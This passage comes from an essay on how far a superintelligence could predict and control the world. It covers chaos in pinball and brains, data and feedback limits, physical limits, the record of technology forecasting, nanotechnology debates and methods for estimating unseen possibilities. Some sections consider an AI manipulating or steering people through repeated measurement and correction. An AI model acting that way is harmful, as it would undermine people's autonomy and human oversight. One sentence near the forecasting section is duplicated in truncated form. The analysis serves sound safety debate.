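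A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time *t* is about ε₀·e^(λ*t*). A prediction stops being useful when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

*T* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε₀).

The prediction horizon, *T*, grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time. Weather simulations remain useful for about ten days. After that, Heninger and Johnson note, they do worse than guesses based on the location's past weather.

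The AI Impacts work also uses the example of pinball. A ball that hits a round pin slightly off the expected spot bounces away at a slightly different angle. Let *R* be the radius of the ball plus the radius of the pin. In a nearly head-on collision, an error of ε in the ball's path changes its direction by an angle of about 2ε/*R*. After the ball travels a distance *L* to the next pin, the error has grown to about ε(1 + 2*L*/*R*). If *L* is twice *R*, each bounce multiplies the error by five. The table shows how many bounces the error then takes to reach one centimetre.

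| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.0 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.4 |

Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely, to a nanometre instead of a millimetre, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Nobody can improve the measurement forever, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of an object. A superintelligence could predict a few more bounces than a person with good instruments, but not a long game.

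Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. An agent may be able to work out how often the ball will hit each pin without knowing where it will be after 50 bounces. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems, even the long-run averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about the brain, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions and predictably in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether it can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change a person's actions.

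This seems plausible for the exact timing of a thought or for a choice between two equally attractive options, but less plausible for everything people do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that human brains have got people to the Moon. Brains could not do this without some reliable way of learning from their surroundings. An agent could influence people by using the regularities in how they learn, even if it could not predict their exact thoughts.

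### Steering without predicting

Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a superintelligence would not need to predict everything, using examples like houses that keep the rain out even though people cannot predict the weather a month ahead. A skilled pinball player tries to keep the ball within reach of the flippers and away from more chaotic parts of the table. An agent asked to solve a problem could likewise choose plans that would work however the chaotic parts turned out.

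A superintelligence could also keep making corrections. If a player could measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and correct its path exactly, the error would grow to only half a millimetre by the next pin, however many bounces had come before. Heninger and Johnson's logarithm, which limits how far ahead an agent can predict from one measurement, therefore doesn't limit how long the agent can control something it keeps measuring.

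Chaos can even make control easier, because it amplifies deliberate pushes as well as errors. In the pinball example, moving the ball sideways by a micrometre changes its position by more than a centimetre six bounces later. But to choose the right push, the player has to know the ball's position to better than a micrometre and calculate the bounces that follow.

The best counter-argument in the discussion is that an agent must keep intervening to steer a chaotic system, because the system soon stops doing what the agent wanted once contact is lost. One commenter suggests that a person might escape an AI system's influence by going on a nature retreat, but acknowledges that this depends on a big assumption about chaos in human minds. People can also resist, and someone who reacts quickly may be able to undo an agent's moves without being as intelligent as the agent.

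Doctors already control parts of the body that they cannot predict exactly. They adjust a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin after repeated blood tests, because food and other medicines change the drug's effect. A superintelligence could do this more precisely if it had better sensors. It could not correct the effects of a one-time change to a brain in this way unless it could keep measuring and adjusting afterward.

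Many biological systems are not chaotic in ways that make them hard to predict. The body keeps its temperature within a narrow range, for example, so its temperature is much easier to predict than a pinball's path. This regulation also tends to make small disturbances fade instead of grow, so an agent trying to change such a system has to overcome the body's corrections.

Heninger and Johnson show that some tasks have ceilings, but not that people are close to those ceilings in biology. The commenters discussing manipulation disagreed about how much the ceilings matter. One said that many people are already skilled manipulators without superhuman prediction. The persuasion experiments partly support this claim, although most of the effects did not last.

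### Data and feedback

An agent may also fail to predict something that is not chaotic because it lacks data. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes this part of an argument against Bostrom's claim that an AI system could rapidly make itself superintelligent. Sebastian Benthall describes prediction with Bayes' rule,

P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) · P(*H*)/P(*D*),

where P(*H*|*D*) is the probability of a hypothesis *H* after someone has seen the data *D*, and P(*H*) is its prior probability, from before they saw the data.

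Benthall identifies four ways an agent could predict better. It can calculate Bayes' rule more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior probabilities, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose those without data. Finally, it can get better data, which requires interacting with the world.

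For example, one transporter in the minimal cell may import sugar, or it may instead import building blocks for DNA and RNA. If both hypotheses fit all the existing data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. No amount of intelligence would make those data favour either hypothesis, so a superintelligence would need an experiment to distinguish them.

Benthall acknowledges that his argument is not decisive. It shows that prediction has limits, but people could be very far from calculating everything that existing data imply. The rule also starts with a set of hypotheses, and biologists do not have a complete one. Someone who thinks of a new hypothesis can sometimes learn a lot from old data, as Einstein did from Mercury's orbit. A superintelligence could therefore use existing data to discover an option people had not considered, although it might need an experiment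 to confirm that it worked.

Writing about limits in general, Kaj Sotala accepts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that noise builds up over time and that longer predictions can require exponentially more measurements. But he says this does not imply that humans are close to the limit, and he concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

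His review of research on expertise also shows how much performance depends on feedback. In some professions, experienced people perform little better than beginners. In a 1992 survey, James Shanteau counted weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Psychologists usually wait longer to find out, and the outcome may have many causes.

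Weather forecasters belong in the first group even though the weather is chaotic. They get quick feedback, so they learn to predict well within the time range that chaos allows. Several of the worst-performing professions try to predict what people will do. They may do badly partly because people are unpredictable, but poor feedback makes even the predictable parts of human behavior hard to learn.

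Sotala's evidence comes from humans, and an AI system could get some kinds of feedback much faster than a psychologist. If it talked with millions of people, it could quickly learn which replies kept them talking. But it would still have to wait a year to learn how a conversation had affected someone's life over that year. In the earlier model of choosing among many options, slow feedback would keep *r*, the accuracy of the agent's estimates, low for the long-term effects that control would require.

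### Physical limits and obstacles to progress

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), states that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. To meet the report's standard for superintelligence, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

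A superintelligence would still face the limits of physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Moving matter takes time and energy, and experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. Measurements have finite precision. Some mathematical problems have no general method of solution, and others take impractically long to solve exactly.

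Several of these limits allow far more than cells do now. Light crosses a cell one micrometre wide in about 3 femtoseconds (3 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), while the minimal cell takes about three hours to double. At body temperature, erasing a bit requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt could in principle power more than 10²⁰ erasures a second. The speed of light and the energy needed for computation therefore do not rule out a much faster cell, although its chemistry may.

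The mathematical limits can also be less restrictive than they seem. Genewein and colleagues point out that many of them describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, often need much less computation.

They admit that it is hard to tell from general limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Exploratory engineering is an attempt to answer such questions one design at a time, by working out from known physics what could be built.

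The theoretical limit of machine intelligence is AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and updates those probabilities with each observation. Under these assumptions, no other agent can do better on average. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can perform its calculations, but even AIXI would have to learn about its surroundings by observing and acting. This supports Benthall's view that data limit every agent, but it does not show how much data a superintelligence would need to understand a cell.

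Genewein and colleagues also list obstacles that could slow AI progress toward superintelligence. They consider it an open question how serious each one is, and suggest ways around all of them.

| Obstacle | What could counter it |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data run out | Simulations, and data that AI systems produce by acting |
| The money, chips and energy required grow too fast | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
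| Today's neural networks prove insufficient | New designs, perhaps with help from AI |
| Research becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out | AI that generates better ideas and needs fewer experiments |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Larger groups of AI systems, or learning by interaction |
| Nobody can measure superhuman performance well enough to improve it | AI that helps create and run evaluations |
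| Governments or companies deliberately slow AI down | Competition between companies and between countries |

Most of these obstacles concern when or whether anyone will build a superintelligence, so they do not count against premise 4, which assumes that one exists. The growing difficulty of research could still matter afterwards. If the easiest discoveries in biology come first, each later one may need more experiments, and the superintelligence's advantage would have to keep growing to maintain the same pace.

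The abstraction barrier, Genewein and colleagues' term for an AI system's possible inability to form new concepts, matters most for unknown unknowns. A system limited to human concepts could still answer many questions that biologists already ask, but it would be much less likely to find options that depend on an idea no human has had.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself under rules its programmers already knew. A system that tried to learn cell biology the same way would need either an accurate simulation of a cell, which nobody has, or many real cells and the time to grow them.

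## How well people have forecast unfamiliar capabilities

Nobody can yet score a forecast of what a superintelligence will do with a cell, but researchers have scored some of the many older technology forecasts whose dates have passed. The results give a rough idea of how often people foresee capabilities unlike the ones they already have.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided bad forecasts into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the facts that show something is possible but refuses to draw the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that nobody has discovered yet. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints part of Clarke's chapter on failures of imagination.

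Clarke's example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when engineers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a *New York Times* prediction, published about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years to develop.

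Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Comte did not know that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in light. Physicists used those lines to identify elements in the Sun about two years after he died. Clarke also describes X-rays, discovered in 1895, which let doctors see inside a living body. He says even the most daring prophet had never suggested this.

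Comte named a capability, finding out what stars are made of, but did not foresee how to do it. With X-rays, according to Clarke, people had not even thought of the capability. He may exaggerate, because nineteenth-century doctors already used mirrors and tubes to look into the throat and bladder, and would have understood the wish to see further. But they had not imagined rays that pass through flesh. Whether X-rays were an unknown unknown therefore depends on how broadly we describe the capability.

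Contraptions' *Good Forecasting Takes Strong Nerves* reports that Clarke considered failures of nerve more common than failures of imagination. If so, braver forecasters could have avoided most failures using facts they already had. But failures of nerve are also easier to find afterwards, because people often reject ideas in print, while a possibility nobody thought of leaves no record.

### What Rutherford got wrong

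In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Clarke calls this a failure of imagination, because Rutherford did not allow for a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. Chemists discovered such a reaction, the fission of uranium, at the end of 1938, and physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942.

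Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends Rutherford by quoting more of what he said. Discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, he accepted that a collision could release much more energy than the proton had supplied, but said the process would not produce energy on average. He was right about that method but, if he meant what he said, wrong to extend the conclusion to every way of transforming atoms. The press made the claim sound even broader. Today in Science History cites a *New York Herald Tribune* headline that began "Atom Powered World Absurd".

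One of the facts Rutherford needed was already known. In 1932 his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge and can therefore enter a nucleus without being pushed away. Rutherford's remark bothered another physicist, Leo Szilard, who realised later in 1933 that neutrons might sustain a chain reaction. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, each round of the reaction could double the number of nuclei. After 80 rounds there would be 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know whether any element would behave this way.

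Clarke wrote that no scientist could ever have predicted the atomic bomb or the nuclear reactor. Szilard is at least a partial counterexample, since he worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission. The facts available in 1933 suggested how people might release nuclear energy, but didn't show that they could. Rutherford's error therefore looks like a mixture of Clarke's two kinds, failure of nerve and failure of imagination.

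Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy may have been deliberate. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper the blog Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford saw that neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as worried that people might release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. A commenter on the blog doubts that an ambitious scientist would hide a discovery for that reason. If Jenkin is right, the forecast did not reflect what Rutherford believed, and neither of Clarke's labels fits it.

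Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons but could not predict when they would be built. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when he warned the US government about them in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

### Scoring long-range forecasts

Famous cases cannot show how well people usually forecast, because anyone can pick successes or failures to support their view. For Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is difficult to learn much from any of them.

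Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. They might have meant a single vaccine against all these diseases, which does not exist, or separate vaccines against the most important ones, many of which exist. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was close.

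Muehlhauser's examples of precise forecasts mostly concern things people were already measuring, such as population, fuel efficiency and carbon dioxide. Most of his vague examples describe new capabilities, including "high-IQ machines". The vagueness may be hard to avoid, because something that does not exist yet has no agreed unit of measurement. So the forecasts that are easiest to score are often the least informative about unfamiliar capabilities.

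Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed to be 50 percent sure of each forecast, but badly if they claimed 90 percent. Most of the studies also lacked a simple method, such as random guessing, to compare the forecasters with. The psychologist Philip Tetlock solved this problem in his research on political forecasting by fixing the possible answers in advance. If a question asks whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guess is right a third of the time. But this requires a complete list of possible answers, and nobody can write one when the outcome is something no one has thought of.

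Muehlhauser found that the accuracy of the expert forecasts in Tetlock's work declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. People sometimes cite that work as evidence that expert forecasts become no better than chance after five years, and he had based his assumption on this claim. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, few of his ten-year forecasts had come due.

### The science-fiction writers

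*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports a more direct attempt. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had thought about technology but were famous for their fiction, not for being right. He asked the research group Arb to score predictions from their non-fiction, and Arb searched about a third of it. The table covers predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. The final column counts only those that Arb rated as difficult, meaning that they went beyond existing trends, were oddly detailed, or had no trend to build on.

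| Author | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right, excluding unclear | Share right, including unclear | Difficult predictions, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 and 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 and 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 and 16 |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on a phone screen. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be fairly unexciting, which Karnofsky found less impressive. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

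The scores depend partly on the scorer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's essay objects that Arb marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The first person reached orbit twelve years later, so the objection seems fair. Arb was generous elsewhere, and counted a passage as correct when it only asked what computers might do to professional sport. A strict scorer would leave that passage out and might mark near misses as wrong.

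Other forecasters have done worse. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a large set of predictions about 2009 and 2019, which were scored by two projects that Karnofsky cites. The 2009 predictions were split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil relied heavily on the idea that technological progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. He had extrapolated a biological trend without a good account of what was driving it, and over that decade life expectancy in the United States rose by about 0.2 years a year.

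*The Year 2000*, a well-known book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, did better. A later review judged about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. On Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 percent confident, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks people too often conclude that they knew nothing. An interesting prediction about events decades away is worth hearing even if it has only a 40 percent chance of being right. But most of these predictions concerned machines, space travel and daily life, so the same forecasters may not do as well on cells or brains.

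t does not follow that the same forecaster would do as well on cells or brains, since most of these predictions concerned machines, space travel and daily life.

Detailed knowledge of a field seems to help people forecast, but not reliably. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, which became public in an antitrust case, correctly expected the web browser to become a platform for other software. But in 2007 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Clarke thought great expertise could be a handicap. According to his First Law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. Experts can often see where current work is leading, but this ability does not help them rule out a discovery nobody has made.

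*Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey. It describes past futurists as fairly accurate about what technology could eventually do, as long as they respected known physics. They were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict details or long-term social effects.

### What a hit rate leaves out

All these scores measure precision, the share of predictions that came true. The argument about unknown unknowns concerns recall, the share of important developments that somebody had predicted.

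Suppose a forecaster in 1925 lists 20 future developments in biology and 10 of them happen. The list's precision is 50 percent, but its recall depends on how many important developments took place in total. If there were 12, the forecaster missed two, and the recall is 83 percent. If there were 100, the forecaster missed 90, and the recall is 10 percent.

Measuring recall, the share of actual developments that people forecast, would require a list of developments compiled without looking at the forecasts, such as the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in medicine. Researchers could then search older writing for signs that people had expected them. The result would depend on how strictly they matched predictions to developments. "Doctors will see inside the body" might count as a prediction of X-rays, or it might be too general. Even a careful study would leave out possibilities that people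 had not yet discovered.

Asimov's and Clarke's records show that thoughtful people can list some real future capabilities, but not how many they leave out. The records therefore do not count against the argument.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts about AI avoid some of the problems Muehlhauser found because they give probabilities for precise outcomes. Between June and October 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their answers to 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

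Forecasters did less well on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the results language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
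| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The three results were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all three scores. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three would happen, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 43. If one cause explained all three, the chance could have been as high as 7.2 percent for the superforecasters and 21.4 percent for the experts. Both groups may have made mostly one error, underestimating how fast language models would improve.

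The superforecasters made a larger error about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. According to If Anyone Builds It, they gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal result by 2025, and AI systems achieved one in July of that year. Good forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, which may have hurt them here because AI was improving faster than its past record suggested.

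The same page reports that in 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Their estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. In all these examples, people underestimated the pace of AI progress, but earlier forecasters often overestimated it. The 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000 was too early on any strict reading, and so was Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century.

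These errors all concern the date or strength of capabilities that already had names. Before anyone could forecast a score on MATH, somebody had to write the problems and decide what counted as a correct answer. A tournament needs questions that people can settle later, so it can test only known unknowns. A participant could have forecast all 38 questions perfectly without thinking of any capability the questions left out.

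If people underestimate how quickly AI systems improve at tasks they can describe, they may also underestimate how soon those systems will gain abilities they cannot describe. But that error would not show how many such abilities there are, or whether any of them are important. A benchmark cannot show this either, because a perfect score demonstrates only that a system can do the tasks tested.

### Abilities that nobody had listed

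Better evidence would be an AI ability that no forecaster had listed before it appeared. Most of the obvious candidates are new ways of doing something people already wanted. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text, could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. Researchers had long wanted machines that could learn from a few examples, but many had expected this to require specially designed training methods. As with Comte and the stars, people had named the capability but had not foreseen how it would be achieved. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas also served a goal that programmers had pursued for decades.

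A stronger candidate comes from medicine, where researchers at Google reported in 2018 that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it would identify which was which about 97 percent of the time. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for more than a century without knowing they contained this information. The network could also estimate a person's age to within about three years on average.

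A forecaster who had written "AI will find patterns in medical images that doctors miss" could claim to have predicted that AI would identify a person's sex from an image of the retina, but that entry would not have led anyone to look for it. An even broader entry, such as "AI will do everything better than people", would cover every future ability without helping anyone prepare for any of them. Making the entries on a list more general reduces the number of capabilities it misses, but also makes it less informative.

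The retina result modestly supports the argument. A system far short of superintelligence found something in existing data about the body that experts had not thought to look for. This is also some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a better mind could learn a lot from old observations. However, the ability has little practical use, because doctors usually know a patient's sex already. A single example cannot show how often important information is hidden in this way.

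The researchers found this ability only because they had records of each patient's sex and thought to train the network to predict it. AI systems may already have other abilities that people have not noticed because no one has tested for them.

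## Methods for possibilities nobody has listed

Any list of capabilities may be incomplete, but a forecaster can still learn something about what is missing. Physics can show that a machine nobody has built would work. The rate of past surprises suggests how soon to expect another, and a long record of survival limits how dangerous undiscovered natural hazards can be. Probability theory has ways to allow for arguments that may be wrong and for possibilities that someone has only just thought of. People devised these methods for other problems, and each runs into trouble when applied to a superintelligence.

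### Existence proofs and exploratory engineering

Algae prove that solar-powered factories can copy themselves, even though nobody knows how to build one from scratch. Exploratory engineering uses calculation to assess whether machines that do not occur in nature are also possible.

Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the printed version of his 1959 lecture, used both a physical calculation and an example from biology. His cube for storing all the world's books contains 10¹⁷ atoms, or about 464,000 along each edge. At a typical spacing of 0.27 nanometres, the cube is about 0.125 millimetres wide, as he calculated. Feynman knew that 100 atoms per bit would be enough because DNA uses about 50.

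Engineers are further from this density than Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a memory card suggests. Their figure of 0.6 millimetres a side for the card's storage element looks too small. The whole card, including its casing, measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres and stores about five million times fewer bits per cubic millimetre than Feynman's cube. But Feynman's result does not depend on engineers reaching this density, since DNA already does.

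In 1998 Robert Freitas applied exploratory engineering to the human body by designing an artificial red blood cell. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies supplement describes the design, a pressurised sphere of diamond or corundum one micron across. Freitas calculated that the sphere could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but his design uses only 1,000, a hundredfold safety margin. It would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as natural red blood cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours.

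The strength of diamond is fairly easy to calculate, but predicting how a body would react to billions of hard spheres in its blood is much harder. For that, Freitas relied mainly on the fact that some medical devices already have diamond-like coatings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might not work, but reply that engineers need only one design to succeed, even if a thousand others fail. If a thousand designs each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be over 99 percent. But designs can also fail for a shared reason. If the body reacted badly to any hard particle in the blood, trying a thousand versions would not improve the chance of success.

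### Drexler's machines and Smalley's fingers

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that once people could design proteins, they could build molecular machines that hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions, then use those machines to make more general devices to complex atomic specifications. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he calculated what some of these devices could do. One later design in the same style is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule.

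Drexler chose designs that he could analyse, even when better ones probably existed. His computers used sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic parts that small. Four years later, he and Ralph Merkle analysed a less conservative design and estimated that it would release 10,000 times less heat per operation. *Nanosystems* also sketched a manipulator arm that would have needed millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. Nobody has built any of these designs, so the revised figures are calculations too. They suggest that a careful lower bound can be thousands of times below what is possible.

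Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing in 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so a machine that controlled all of them would need several fingers in a space about a nanometre wide. The fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

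Drexler replied in an open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that his machines did not have or need such fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes, they would bring molecules together in the right position to react. The letter opens a 2003 exchange between Drexler and Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley answered that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes need water, which rules out many of the materials engineers want, such as steel and silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without a liquid. Smalley still doubted that pushing molecules together would produce the right reactions.

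The ribosome settles part of this dispute, because it positions molecules and builds what its instructions specify. But it shows only that its own kind of chemistry is possible. Nature contains no machine that assembles diamond parts in a vacuum, so the case for one rests on calculation. In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove and replace single silicon atoms mechanically. That supports Drexler's claims about individual steps, but it doesn't show that a factory could reliably perform the billions of steps it would need.

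Exploratory engineering also depends on someone thinking of the machine and deciding to analyse it. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler and two co-authors, claims that scientists could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology forty years earlier, though they could not have built it. If so, nearly everyone left it off their lists for decades, although the necessary physics was available. A chapter on the Foresight Institute's website calls the timetable unpredictable because it depends on what people choose to work on.

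For cells, the method gives a respectable minimum that includes everything organisms already do and whatever sound calculations add. It gives much less for the brain. A human brain proves that a machine can learn and reason on about 20 watts, but nobody can calculate from physics what a particular change to a brain would do.

### Estimating the chance of something new

I. J. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, had already published a way to estimate how much a set of observations has missed. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the Second World War. Suppose a biologist catches 100 insects in a forest, and 8 of them belong to species that appear only once in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect will belong to a new species is

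*N*₁/*n* = 8/100 = 8%,

where *N*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the total number of insects.

To see why, we can pick one of the 100 insects at random and imagine that the biologist has not caught it yet. It would belong to a new species only if it were one of the 8 insects whose species appears once, so the chance is 8 in 100. The next insect is in nearly the same position, as long as it comes from the same forest and the biologist catches it in the same way.

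The biologist has learned something about unseen species without describing any of them. But the 8 percent is an estimate of their total probability, not of how many there are. It could consist of 80 species with a 0.1 percent chance each or 8,000 with a 0.001 percent chance each. It also doesn't indicate whether any of them would be important.

Good and George Toulmin later extended the method to estimate how many new kinds a longer search would find. Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, 29 five times, and so on. For another two years of trapping, the expected number of new species is

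*N*₁ − *N*₂ + *N*₃ − *N*₄ + …,

which comes to about 75. For another four years, twice as long as the original search, the formula multiplies the terms by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The sum then begins 236 − 296 + 352 − 384 + 928, and the later terms swing so widely that the answer is useless. In this simple form, the method can look ahead only about as far as people have already searched.

That limit would matter even if a superintelligence searched biology as people do, only faster, because it could soon do many times more searching than biologists have ever done. If it searched differently, the assumption that its discoveries come from the same source as ours would fail too. Suppose a historian sorts the ideas in grandmasters' chess games and estimates an 8 percent chance that the next idea will be new. That estimate may be fair for a grandmaster's next idea, but it does not apply to AlphaZero's.

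The answer also depends on how finely people sort their observations. A historian who counts every small variation as a separate idea will find many more ideas that occur only once, and will therefore expect more novelty. Capabilities lack the fairly clear boundaries that insect species have, as the case of X-rays showed.

### Bounds from survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates an upper limit on the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes. It bases the estimate on how long our species has survived, which is at least 200,000 years. Our ancestors lived through every natural hazard present during that time, whether or not anyone has since identified it. Adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards would have left out any hazard that nobody had discovered.

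If the risk of extinction has a constant rate *μ* per year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, our species would have had only about 2 chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The table gives the limits for different starting points. The chance of survival would have been below 10 percent for rates above the middle column, and below one in a million for rates above the right-hand column.

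| Record of survival | Annual risk probably below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Survivorship bias could make the past look safer than it was, because nobody could do this calculation if our ancestors had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this bias by assuming that a species must take a further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own history. When they modelled the step as a single chance event, the limits changed by less than a factor of two, even if the event would normally take billions of years.

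The reason is that if extinction were very likely, the few species that reached this step would usually have reached it early and would look back on a short history instead of one lasting 200,000 years. The limits fail only if reaching the step early is almost impossible, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. Their limits also agree with records of other species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years.

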